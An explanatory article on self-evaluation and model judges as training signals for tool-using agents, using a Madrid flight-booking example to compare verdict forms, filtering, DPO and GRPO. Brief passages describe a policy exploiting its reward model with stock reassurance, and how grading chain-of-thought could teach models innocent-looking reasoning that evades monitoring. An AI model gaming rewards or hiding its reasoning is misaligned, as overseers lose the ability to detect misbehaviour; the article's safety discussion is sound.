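# Self-evaluation prompts as a training signal for tool-using AI agents

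## What does it mean for an agent to grade its own tool calls?

A self-evaluation prompt asks a language model to score, compare or classify its own outputs or those of a copy of itself. Developers can collect the model's replies, called verdicts, and use them in training to decide which examples the model learns from, which of two actions it learns to prefer, or how much reward an attempt earns. The practice started with chat assistants and has spread to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running outside software such as a web search, a database or a booking system.

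Grading for training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, while asking a model to check its work before it answers does not. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) builds an elaborate grading scheme for office tasks and uses it to revise an agent's output and pick the best version, but leaves the agent's weights unchanged. A wrong grade in that system spoils one piece of work, whereas a wrong grade in training alters the weights and can lead to errors in tasks that nobody has graded.

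### Two seats to Madrid

Suppose a user in London asks an agent for two seats to Madrid on "3/4". In Britain that means 3 April. The agent has a flight-search tool, which takes an origin, a destination, a date and a number of passengers, and it also has a hotel-search tool. To use either one it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the text in front of the model. Here are four calls the agent might make:

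| Call | Tool | Arguments | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flight search | London, Madrid, 3 April, 2 passengers | Nothing |
| B | Flight search | London, Madrid, 4 March, 2 passengers | Month and day swapped |
| C | Flight search | London, Madrid, 3 April | No passenger number |
| D | Hotel search | Madrid, 3 April, 2 guests | Wrong tool |

The flight tool returns real flights for both A and B without an error message, but B's flights leave a month too early. Software can catch the error in C if the tool's definition marks the passenger number as required. D is a well-formed hotel search that the user did not ask for.

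A real task usually takes several tool calls. *ReAct* (2022) introduced a pattern in which the model writes a thought and then an action, receives an observation, and repeats these steps until it submits an answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this pattern as dominant for tool-using agents. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer.

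The model being trained is called the policy, because training treats it as a rule for choosing the next action. In the notation of *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the policy $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ samples each action from a distribution that depends on the task $x$ and the state $s_t$, a summary of what has happened so far: $a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t, x)$. Because actions are sampled, the same request can produce call A on one attempt and call B on the next. Training changes the probability of each call using a reward, a number assigned to an attempt or to a step within it. In the simplest setup, the whole attempt, or trajectory $\tau$, gets a reward of $R(\tau) = 1$ if the task succeeded and $R(\tau) = 0$ if it did not.

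### One round of training

Self-graded training runs in rounds. The policy first attempts the flight request several times, producing, say, calls A to D. The judge then receives a prompt with the request, one or more of the calls and some criteria, and returns a verdict. The verdict may be a score, a choice between two calls, or a category. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), for example, the judge must label one criterion at a time as satisfied, violated or not applicable, and quote the offending action word for word.

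The verdicts are then used for training in one of three ways. Filtering keeps only the accepted calls as examples to imitate. Preference pairs match a better call with a worse one, and DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the policy on these pairs without a separate reward model. The verdict can also serve as a reward, for example in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which credits each attempt based on how it compares with other attempts at the same task. The updated policy then makes new attempts for the next round.

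Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran this loop on chat answers, without tools. Their model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each answer three times from 0 to 5. The researchers averaged the three scores. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair, unless their scores were equal. The researchers trained a second model on 3,964 of these pairs. That model then wrote and scored its own answers, which produced 6,942 pairs for training a third.

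Even this loop drew on outside material. Yuan and colleagues started from 3,200 human-written examples of good answers. They also taught the model to grade using 1,630 examples, each accepted only if its scores ranked the answers in the same order as human raters had. A separate, fixed chat model generated the new prompts.

### Why use a model's own verdicts?

Human labels take time and money. The usual method for training assistants, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people compare pairs of answers and trains a reward model to predict their choices. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) says this typically takes tens of thousands of comparisons, and reports using 135,296 for helpfulness alone. Labelling tool calls probably takes even more time and money, since the labeller has to know what the tool accepts and what its results mean.

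A grader with a written reference answer doesn't have to rely on opinion. *One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule to score a tool call against a known correct one. A call with the wrong tool name gets zero, and any other call gets the share of arguments that match. On the flight request, with A as the reference, B and C would each score 0.75 because three of four arguments match, and D would score 0. But somebody has to supply the reference, and Li and colleagues note that most existing methods depend on verified tool-call trajectories, which limits them to domains where such records exist.

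Mechanical checks that need no reference tend to be shallow. *SEARL* (2026) includes a reward for any tool call that executes and returns valid output, and A and B earn the same reward on that component. For open-ended work, a full automatic check may not exist. Feng and colleagues describe a weekly report that lists a completion rate of 92% when the source rows give 78%. The report passes a test that the file exists. It can also pass a model judge that grades the report as a whole, so using a model as the judge does not by itself solve the problem.

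A single reward at the end of a task does not show which step failed, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, observes that this signal grows sparser and noisier per step as tasks lengthen. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) points out that copying the final reward to every step reinforces redundant actions in successful attempts and discourages useful actions in failed ones. If the agent makes the pointless hotel search D, then the correct flight search A, and books the right seats, D gets full credit. If it makes call A and then books the wrong fare, training penalizes the correct search along with the booking.

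Zhang and colleagues showed how much information a final reward can leave unused at the start of training. They sampled attempts at long tasks from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and 96.5% of them failed. When attempts were grouped by task, 85.6% of the groups contained no successes, so a method that compares final rewards within a group learns nothing from those groups. Yet human annotators and a strong model judge found something useful, such as a valid operation or measurable progress, in 72.2% of the actions within failed attempts. These figures describe a weak starting point, and a larger model would presumably fail less often.

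Self-evaluation can recover some of that information without deciding whether the task succeeded. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the policy writes summaries of its progress and cites turns as critical. The outcome reward still comes from outside the policy, and the citations help determine which steps receive more of it.

These arguments support having some automated judge, but they do not show that it should be the model being trained. The case for that is narrower. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, argue that separate evaluators add cost and can become poorly matched to the policy as its behaviour changes. Yuan and colleagues argue more ambitiously that a frozen reward model cannot improve during training, while a model that both answers and grades might improve at both.

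### From Constitutional AI to tool-using agents

The influential version of this idea is Constitutional AI, a method that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic developed to make an assistant less harmful without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles and started with an assistant already trained with human feedback to be helpful. It answered provocative prompts, criticised its own answers using a randomly chosen principle, and revised them. The researchers then used the revisions to train a pretrained model that had no assistant training yet.

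In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the researchers gave a "feedback model" two answers and a principle, and it chose the less harmful answer. Its choices produced 182,831 comparisons, which the researchers mixed with the human comparisons for helpfulness to train a reward model. Bai and colleagues also saw an early case of a policy exploiting its reward model. Models trained for too long could add stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to hostile prompts.

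In Constitutional AI, the reward source stayed fixed while the policy trained against it. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues instead used each round's model to judge the training data for the next round. They reported gains over successive rounds, though the gains were smaller in mathematics and reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addressed the weakness in mathematics by judging single reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

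In *ReST meets ReAct*, Aksitov, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2023) repeatedly trained a search agent on its own past trajectories, using AI feedback. They started with a large prompted model and, after two rounds, had a small fine-tuned one. In *iTool*, Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained tool use iteratively on fine-grained preference pairs. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, describes reinforcement learning that combines checkable rewards with a "self-critique rubric reward", in which the model learns from evaluating its own outputs against written criteria. According to the developer's site, Kimi, a model judge also filtered simulated tool-use sessions before they became training data.

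By 2026 the grading had moved inside the trajectory. In Wang and colleagues' method, the policy writes a short assessment of its progress before each action. Positive assessments score +0.1, neutral ones 0 and negative ones −0.1, and training adds the total to the reward from the environment. For the first 40 training steps, the assessments guide the agent's actions but don't affect its reward, because the researchers do not trust a model's self-assessments early in training.

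### Who is the judge?

Descriptions of these systems use the word "self" loosely. Bai and colleagues write that the harmlessness labels come from "the language model itself", but a few lines later they call the feedback model "independent". Both descriptions are partly true, because the judge was typically a pretrained model from the same laboratory but was not the policy being trained.

Four kinds of judge can grade an agent's tool calls. A self-judge is either the current policy, with the same weights that choose the actions, or a frozen copy, with the policy's weights from an earlier moment. Any other model is an outside judge, which can be related or unrelated to the policy. A related model shares a family or much of its training with the policy, while an unrelated model comes from a different developer and a different training run. The same judge can be related to one agent and unrelated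 to another. Li and colleagues built their tool-call judges from Qwen3 models, so those judges are related to a Qwen3 agent but not to a Llama agent.

| System | Who judged | Who was trained | What came from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, revision stage | The helpful assistant, on its own answers | A pretrained model | Written principles; human feedback behind the assistant |
| Bai and colleagues, reinforcement learning stage | A pretrained model, or the helpful assistant when it reasoned step by step | The model from the revision stage | Written principles; human labels for helpfulness |
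| Yuan and colleagues | The current round's model | The next round's model | Human seed examples; prompts from a fixed model |
| Wang and colleagues | The current policy | The same policy | The environment's reward for success |

An agent graded by its current policy has a grader that keeps up with its behaviour, but the grader's standards can shift during training. Feng and colleagues object to any reward that changes while an agent is optimizing against it, because an apparent gain may then come from the change in the reward. A frozen copy keeps the same standards but gradually goes out of date. Yuan and colleagues use a loop that falls between the two, in which the same weights produce both the answers and the scores. The scores stay fixed while the policy trains on them, and the judge changes only when the next round begins.

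Suppose the policy made call B because it tends to read "3/4" as 4 March, having been trained on so much text that puts the month first. A frozen copy has the same tendency and will probably approve the call. A related model may well approve it too. An unrelated model is more likely to catch the mistake, but it could still miss it, since it may have learned from much the same American text. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) reports that judges can also favour models similar to themselves, so similarity between judge and policy can distort a score even when neither misreads the date.

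An outside judge also makes results harder to interpret. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to judge whether each tool call was necessary, and penalizes the policy for calls that were not. If an agent improves with such a judge, some of the improvement may come from the judge's knowledge. The same gain with a self-judge would be more surprising and would need a different explanation.

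## How is the model asked to judge a tool call?

The same model can pass or fail the same tool call depending on how the question is worded and what evidence the prompt includes.

### Forms of verdict

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, define three common forms. Given a request $x$ and one response $y$, a judge $J$ can return a score, $J(x, y) = s(x, y)$. Given two responses, it can return the better one. Given more than two, it can return the best. Their notation treats both kinds of choice as picking the response with the highest score:

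$$J(x, y_1, \dots, y_n) = \arg\max_i \, s(x, y_i)$$

A prompted model may prefer call A to call B and B to C, yet choose C over A, which no set of fixed scores could produce.

A judge can also rank all the candidates, as in Agent Q, a web-browsing agent whose model ranks possible next actions. It can assign a category such as "prediction wrong", one of four that LoopTool, a training system for tool-calling models, uses. Or it can work through a rubric, a written list of criteria, and return a result for each one. For the four calls in the Madrid example, the forms compare like this:

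| Form of verdict | Times the judge runs | What developers learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for each call | 4 | A rough level of quality and an order, often with ties | The reason for the score |
| Choice between two calls | 6 to cover every pair, 3 to find one winner | Which call is better | Whether either call is acceptable |
| Ranking of all four | 1 | A complete order | Whether any call is acceptable |
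| Category for each call | 4 | The type of error | How serious the error is |
| Five-criterion rubric for each call | 4, or 20 with a separate prompt per criterion | Which criteria the call fails | How to weigh one failure against another |

Comparing every pair of $n$ candidates takes $n(n-1)/2$ runs, so eight calls need 28, or 56 if each pair is compared in both orders. Scoring takes one run per call, so eight calls need eight runs, or 24 if we average three scores per call, as Yuan and colleagues did. Ranking takes only one run, but the prompt has to include every candidate and may be enormous for long trajectories.

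Comparison also forces the judge to pick a winner when both tool calls are wrong, as C and D are. Training would then push the policy towards a bad call because the other one was even worse. A judge that gives each call a score or a category can reject both.

### What there is to check

A judge of tool calls can check whether the agent needed a tool, chose the right one and gave it the right arguments. If the judge is given the whole trajectory, it can also check the order of the calls, how the agent used the results and whether the agent finished the task. A program can do part of this work with very little computation by comparing each call with the tool's schema, a machine-readable definition that lists the tool's arguments, their types and which of them are required.

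| Question | What a program can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent need a tool? | Whether it made a call | Whether it already had the answer |
| Did it choose the right tool? | Whether the tool exists | Whether the tool suits the request |
| Are the arguments right? | Whether compulsory arguments are present and have valid types | Whether the values match what the user meant |
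| Is the order right? | Whether a booking call has the flight number it needs | Whether an earlier call was a waste |
| Did the agent use the result? | Whether a copied price matches the tool's output | Whether the agent drew the right conclusion |
| Did it finish the task? | Whether a booking exists | Whether it is the booking the user wanted |

A schema check can catch only C among the four Madrid calls, so the questions worth asking a model are whether B has the right date and whether D uses the right tool.

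With a reference call, a program can go further. Where Li and colleagues' rule counts matching arguments, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AWPO*, a method for training tool-using models, also give credit for matching tool and argument names:

$$S = \frac{r_{\text{name}} + r_{\text{para}} + r_{\text{value}}}{1 + |T| + \sum_i |v(T_i)|}$$

Here $r_{\text{name}}$ is the overlap between the tool names in the call and in the reference, $r_{\text{para}}$ is the overlap between their argument names, and $r_{\text{value}}$ counts the argument values that match exactly. The denominator is the highest total a call could reach, which is 1 for the names plus the number of reference tools $|T|$ plus the number of reference argument values.

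With A as the reference, there is one tool with four arguments, so the denominator is 6. A scores 6/6. B has the right tool, all four argument names and three correct values, so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. C scores (1 + 0.75 + 3)/6, or 0.79, and D scores 0. The formula counts mismatches but not the damage they do, so B, which has the wrong month, scores higher than C, which has no passenger number, even though C might produce a harmless error message and B could end in tickets for the wrong day.

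### A prompt for the flight request

A short prompt for judging call B could read:

> An assistant received the request "Two seats to Madrid on 3/4, please." It could use a flight search, which takes an origin, destination, date and, optionally, number of passengers, or a hotel search, which takes a city, date and number of guests. It made one call, to the flight search, with the arguments London, Madrid, 4 March and 2 passengers. Judge the call, not the assistant's writing. Did the request need a tool, and is this the right one? For each argument, point to the evidence that it matches what the user meant. If the evidence allows more than one reading, say so. End with one verdict: correct, wrong tool, wrong arguments, or cannot tell.

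A careful judge should answer "cannot tell" here, because the prompt doesn't show whether the user writes the day or the month first. If the prompt also included the line "The user is in London", the judge should answer "wrong arguments" instead. That line would also support London as the origin, which the judge couldn't check before.

Now suppose the prompt leaves out the location and instead includes the tool's result, a list of flights on 4 March with two seats free. The list is not evidence of what the user meant by "3/4", but a judge could still take it as a sign that the call worked and answer "correct".

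The same kind of evidence helps with call C. The tool definition in this prompt makes the number of passengers optional, so C passes the schema check, but the judge can't tell what the tool does when the number is missing. If the result shows a fare for one passenger, the judge can tell that the tool defaults to one.

| Extra evidence in the prompt | Likely verdict on B | Likely verdict on C |
|---|---|---|
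| None | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| The user's location | Wrong arguments | Cannot tell |
| The tool's result | Correct, if the judge mistakes a list of flights for success | Wrong arguments |

These are the verdicts one would expect from a sensible judge, not experimental results. They suggest allowing "cannot tell" as an answer, because a judge without that option has to guess about B, and the guess enters the training data with nothing to distinguish it from other verdicts.

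### What else the judge sees

The conversation so far can also reverse a verdict. If the user had asked for a hotel two messages earlier, D would be a good call. To account for this, Lin and colleagues split a dialogue of $K$ steps into $K$ separate decisions, each with everything that happened before it.

Showing the judge the result of a call is riskier. If the flights on 3 April have sold out and call A returns an empty list, A was still the right call, but a judge shown the empty list may mark it down. SERA, a method for training agents, hides the outcome from its rubric judge. However, hiding results makes errors like the one in C harder to catch.

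A reference answer makes judging much easier, since anyone can see that B's date differs from A's. Xu and colleagues hide the reference from their judge and distinguish this setting from "verification", where the judge receives it. A judge that compares a call with a known answer needs far less understanding of the task, so its success is weak evidence that a model could grade itself unaided. The comparison can also mislead when a task has several good solutions and the reference contains only one.

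The agent's reasoning is the most contentious thing to include in the judge's prompt. Before making call B, the agent might have written "the user wants to fly on 4 March". If the prompt also gives the user's location as London, the judge can use this sentence to identify exactly where the mistake happened, but without the location it may accept the sentence as correct.

OpenAI's objection to showing graders the reasoning is about safety rather than accuracy. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out early guidelines for reinforcement learning on the most capable models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. Developers read that reasoning, or have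 other models read it, to look for signs of misbehaviour. If a grader rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning whatever it is doing, and developers could then no longer use the reasoning to detect misbehaviour.

OpenAI's own training has not always met this standard. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* recounts that graders had access to the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), in some reinforcement learning runs for recent models. OpenAI investigated and presented evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitoring. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with the analysis. So the case for hiding the reasoning rests more on what heavier training of this kind might do than on any damage found in these runs.

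### Two published sets of criteria

Lin and colleagues do the opposite of what OpenAI recommends: in their method, grading the reasoning is the judge's whole purpose. The rule-based formula scores the tool call, and a model judge adds a score between 0 and 1 for the reasoning that led to it. The judge's prompt sets four weighted criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|---|
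| Reasoning path | 35% | Sub-goals, causal links and dependencies between data that match the reference |
| Tool selection | 30% | The right tools in the right sequence, with none missing |
| Parameter setting | 25% | Correct argument names, values, types and formats |
| Execution strategy | 10% | Checks before acting, error handling and a condition for stopping |

The judge must choose one of six scores: 1.00 (a perfect match), 0.90, 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 or 0 (complete failure). It returns the number without an explanation. Missing tools and mismatched parameters lower the score, and an attempt that invents a tool gets either 0.25 or 0.

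The weights and the tiers can give different scores for the same call. Suppose call B's reasoning otherwise matches the reference. One wrong argument out of four removes a quarter of the parameter weight, which leaves a weighted total of 0.94. But the tier descriptions suggest 0.75, the score for a good path with "minor parameter flaws". The judge returns only the final number, so nobody can tell which method it used. Also, 55% of the weight is on tools and parameters, which the formula has already scored, so the "reasoning" score is partly a second score for the call itself.

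Lin and colleagues use Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model, to judge much smaller Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The judge is from the same family as the policies, but no policy grades itself. The judge receives the correct sequence of tool calls, with instructions to treat it as the absolute standard, and reference reasoning that two other models, GPT-4o and GLM-4.6, wrote in advance.

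Their experiments on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, also give some idea of how much such a score can help. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 48.00% before this training and 41.62% after training on the rules alone. Simply adding the judge's score to the rule-based score brought it to 48.12%. The full method, which limits the judge's influence when its scores vary too much, reached 52.12%. The judge's score probably contributed something, but the rules-only run also lacked two other features of the method, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the judge.

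*Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on a small general-purpose agent from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, uses very different criteria. Its rubrics score each turn on, among other things, the accuracy of the tool call and the turn's "information gain", meaning how much it contributes to completing the task. The scores become rewards for individual turns, alongside a reward for the outcome.

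Information gain reveals problems that accuracy misses. If the agent makes call A twice in a row, the second call is as accurate as the first but adds nothing. The hotel search in D returns new information, but none of it brings the user closer to a flight. The judge needs the history and the result of the call to assess this, and a schema and a reference call would not be enough.

During this training, the rate of faulty actions on the developers' validation tasks fell by about 20% relative to the starting point, and the overall score rose from 66.0 to a peak of 71.0. The run combined the rubric rewards with outcome rewards, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the rubrics. Yang and colleagues name the models that graded the finished agent on several benchmarks, including Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but not the judge that applied the rubrics in training. That judge could have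 been the policy, a copy of it or an unrelated model, so the result can't count as evidence for self-evaluation.

### How much does the wording matter?

Judges are sensitive to features of the prompt that are unrelated to quality. Silva and colleagues list position bias, where the order of the answers affects the choice, and verbosity bias, where their length does. A common defence against position bias is to run each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. Wu and colleagues (2025), whose work the survey covers, do this when they ask a model to compare two earlier judgements, and they also weight the verdicts by position. They also corrected for length because their judge favoured longer judgements.

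A simplified calculation shows how judging each pair of calls twice, with the order swapped, can filter out wrong verdicts. Suppose a judge recognises the better call in 60% of pairs and otherwise picks whichever comes first. If the order is random, a single run is right on that 60% plus half of the remaining 40%, or 80% in total. With two runs in opposite orders, the verdicts conflict on the 40% of pairs that the judge can't tell apart. Developers can discard those pairs and keep the other 60%, where both verdicts are correct.

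Real judges also make mistakes that swapping the order of A and B doesn't reveal. A judge that always reads "3/4" as 4 March will prefer B to A in both orders, and this consistency will make the error look reliable.

Measured gains from better judging come mostly from tests on general questions, mathematics and code, so they are only a rough guide to tool calls. Xu and colleagues noted that judges that reason in text before giving a verdict still struggle with exact computation. They trained judges to write and run short programs, up to three per verdict, and tested them on seven public benchmarks. These judges beat strong text-only reasoning judges by up to 6.4% when scoring single responses and by up to 7.7% when choosing between two. Each figure compares different judges within one format, so the results don't show that choosing between responses is more accurate than scoring them. The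 gains also came from training, and rewording a prompt may achieve much less. Running code would help an agent's judge check a total fare or a date format, but it would not reveal which date the user meant by "3/4".

The wording of the rubric can also vary. Silva and colleagues describe four versions of a prompt for assessing judgements: a single overall score, a short rubric, a long rubric with several sentences for each criterion and score range, and a binary rubric that returns "true" only if the judgement meets every criterion. The binary version is easy to turn into a filter, but it discards the most information. On the flight request, it would give B, C and D the same "false".

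Asking the judge to explain its score lets developers see what it relied on and lets a second model examine the explanation. In work by Trivedi and colleagues (2024) that the survey covers, a judge wrote several explained verdicts on the same input and then trained on the better ones. Its explanations after training won 62% of comparisons. However, that figure measures the quality of the explanations, and a judge can write a fluent justification for approving a tool call with the wrong date.

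## How does a verdict become training data or a reward?

Suppose a self-judge scores the four Madrid calls out of 10 and gives A 8, B 9, C 4 and D 2. These invented scores include a plausible mistake. The judge marks C down for the missing passenger number and D down for the wrong tool, but like the policy, it tends to misread "3/4" as 4 March, so it gives B the highest score. Developers can train on these scores in three ways.

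### Filtering: imitate what the judge accepts

Filtering is the simplest. The developers choose a threshold, discard every call that scores below it, and train the policy to reproduce the rest by supervised fine-tuning, the same procedure that teaches a model from human-written examples. It adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{(x,\,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

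Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of accepted examples, $x$ is the policy's full input, including the request, $y$ is the call it made, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the policy assigns to that call given $x$. The loss falls as the accepted calls become more probable.

A threshold of 8 keeps A and B, which then count equally, and drops C and D. C and D may still become rarer, since probabilities add up to one and A and B now take a larger share, but training never uses them as examples of what to avoid. A threshold of 9 would keep only B, so a stricter filter would make the training data worse.

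### Preference pairs: train on the difference

For DPO, the developers pair calls made in response to the same request and mark the higher-scoring call in each pair as preferred. If they require a gap of at least 3 points, the Madrid scores produce four pairs: A over C, A over D, B over C and B over D. A and B are only 1 point apart, and C and D only 2, so the developers leave out those two pairs.

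Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the loss for human preferences between written answers, but it applies equally to tool calls:

$$\ell(y_w, y_l) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

In each pair, $y_w$ is the preferred call and $y_l$ the rejected one. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the model from before this training, so $h(y)$ measures how much a call's log-probability has risen or fallen since then. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training reduces the average of $\ell$ over all the pairs.

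Before the first update, the policy and the reference are identical, so $h$ is 0 for both calls and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of B and halves that of C, the loss on that pair falls to 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Yuan and colleagues used. The scores 9 and 4 determine which calls form a pair and which one wins, but they are not used to calculate the loss.

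### Rewards: use the scores directly

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses the scores themselves. *ToolBrain* (2025), which describes a software framework for training tool-using agents, gives the steps: run the agent several times on the same query, compute a reward for each attempt, convert the rewards into advantages, and update the policy. With $G$ attempts and rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

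$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around that mean. An attempt with a positive advantage becomes more probable and one with a negative advantage less probable, and the size of the advantage sets the strength of the push. The full method also limits how far one update can move a probability and penalizes the policy for drifting too far from a reference model.

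The four Madrid scores have a mean of 5.75 and a standard deviation of 2.86, so A's advantage is (8 − 5.75)/2.86, or 0.79.

| Call | Self-score | Filtering at 8 | DPO with a gap of 3 | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 8 | Kept | Preferred in two pairs | 0.79 |
| B (wrong date) | 9 | Kept | Preferred in two pairs | 1.14 |
| C (no passenger number) | 4 | Discarded | Rejected in two pairs | −0.61 |
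| D (wrong tool) | 2 | Discarded | Rejected in two pairs | −1.31 |

All three methods favour A and B over C and D, so the agent learns to supply the passenger number and to use the flight search. None of them teaches it the right date, because filtering and DPO treat the two dates alike and GRPO reinforces the misread one most strongly.

The agent can still get better for a while. Suppose a policy makes only these four calls, each 25% of the time. An update multiplies each probability by $e$ to the power of the call's advantage, then rescales the results to total 100%. A rises to 36% and B to 51%, while C falls to 9% and D to 4%, so a developer who tracks successful bookings would see an improvement.

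The next group of four might then contain one A and three Bs, with scores of 8, 9, 9 and 9. A's advantage is −1.73 and each B's is 0.58. Training therefore pushes the correct call, A, down harder than it pushed D in the first group, even though A scored only 1 point below the Bs.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes that push so large. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this bias towards groups with little variation and a proposal to remove the division. A's advantage would then be −0.75, which still pushes in the wrong direction but less strongly. However, the textbook notes that training would also give less weight to questions on which a few attempts succeed and the rest fail, and those can be especially informative.

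### What are failed attempts worth?

Filtering discards failed attempts, whereas DPO uses them as the rejected half of a pair and GRPO gives them negative advantages. *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) compared filtering with DPO on WebShop, a simulated online shop that checks whether the agent found the right product, and DPO improved the agent considerably more. The starting model succeeded on 28.6% of test tasks. Fine-tuning on successful attempts raised this to 31.3%, while DPO on pairs of successful and failed attempts raised it to 40.6% according to the paper's text, or 37.5% according to a figure caption.

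Filtering helped much more in their second test, on the restaurant-booking site OpenTable. One round of fine-tuning on 600 successful attempts raised the success rate from 18.6% to 67.2%, and adding DPO raised it to 71.8%. The WebShop model had already trained on demonstrations from that shop, so it probably had less to learn from more successful attempts. In both tests, something other than the policy decided what counted as success. WebShop has its own check, and on OpenTable the outside model GPT-4-V judged the outcome.

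Failures are useful to DPO and GRPO only when there is something to contrast them with. When every response in a GRPO group gets the same score, every advantage is zero. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) note in *LoopTool* that this wastes computation on tasks that are far too easy or too hard for the policy.

A self-judge with a 10-point scale can separate attempts that a pass-or-fail check would treat alike, but this isn't always helpful. Suppose a group contains only C and D, with scores of 4 and 2. Their advantages are 1 and −1, so GRPO trains the policy toward C, a call without a passenger number. A filter at 8 would keep neither call, and DPO with a minimum gap of 3 would form no pair.

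### How big a gap, and what about ties?

Without a minimum gap, the Madrid scores would produce six pairs, including B over A, which is the judge's mistake. The minimum gap excludes that pair because the mistake is small. If the judge had given A a 5 instead of an 8, B over A would also have met the minimum gap.

There is a general case for requiring a gap in quality between the two options. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) assumes that labels are more likely to be wrong when two options are close in quality, which it considers more realistic than assuming that every label is equally likely to be wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) concludes that no method can undo wrong labels on close calls, so it makes sense to keep close calls out of the training data.

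But close pairs also contain the finest distinctions. If the judge had read the date correctly and scored A at 9 and B at 8, a minimum gap of 3 would have removed the only pair that teaches the policy about the date. Yuan and colleagues' rule, which pairs only the highest and lowest scores, is even stricter. On the original scores, it keeps only the pair B over D, so A isn't used in training.

Ties are common when the scale is coarse. In the examples Yuan and colleagues used to teach the model to grade, so many had a score of 4 out of 5 that they removed some of those examples. Averaging three whole-number scores from 0 to 5 gives 16 possible results instead of 6, which reduces ties, though some of the new differences will be noise. The simple solution is to discard tied pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) proposes a version of DPO that can handle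 them. GRPO needs no special rule because equal scores get equal advantages.

### Whole attempts or single steps?

Most tasks take several tool calls, so developers have to decide how much of an attempt each verdict covers. DPO can compare whole attempts by adding up the log-probability ratios of all the actions in each, and GRPO can use one score per attempt. Like a single final reward, both approaches also credit the useless steps in a winning attempt. In *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025), for example, a model judge compares the final answer with the known correct answer, and every step of the attempt gets the same advantage.

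A single-step pair compares two possible next actions after the same history, such as A and D as responses to the original request. This shows exactly which action was better, but the agent has to try both from the same point, which is difficult on a live website where a click may already have made a booking. Steps in the middle of a task also rarely have a verified outcome to grade them by, so single-step training tends to depend more on a model's judgement.

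Putta and colleagues found that the benefit of step-level pairs grew with the length of the task. Compared with DPO on whole attempts, their step-level method added 0.9 percentage points on WebShop, where tasks take 6.8 steps on average, and about 10 points on OpenTable, where they take 13.9. These gains may not come entirely from the pairs, because the step-level method also searched over possible actions and used the model's own rankings.

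GRPO can combine both levels. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes a version that gives turn $k$ of attempt $i$ the advantage

$$A_{i,k} = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} A^{I}_{i,l} + A^{O}_{i}$$

where $K$ is the number of turns, $A^{I}_{i,l}$ compares the reward for turn $l$ with other attempts' rewards at the same turn, and $A^{O}_{i}$ compares the final outcomes. A call gets credit for its own turn, for later turns that it may have made possible, and for the outcome. An early hotel search that adds nothing can then end up with less credit than the flight search that follows it, even though both belong to a successful attempt.

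A trajectory includes text that the agent did not write, such as tool results. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) excludes these results from the training update, so that the agent learns to make tool calls but not to imitate the tools' output.

### Mixing in a verified outcome

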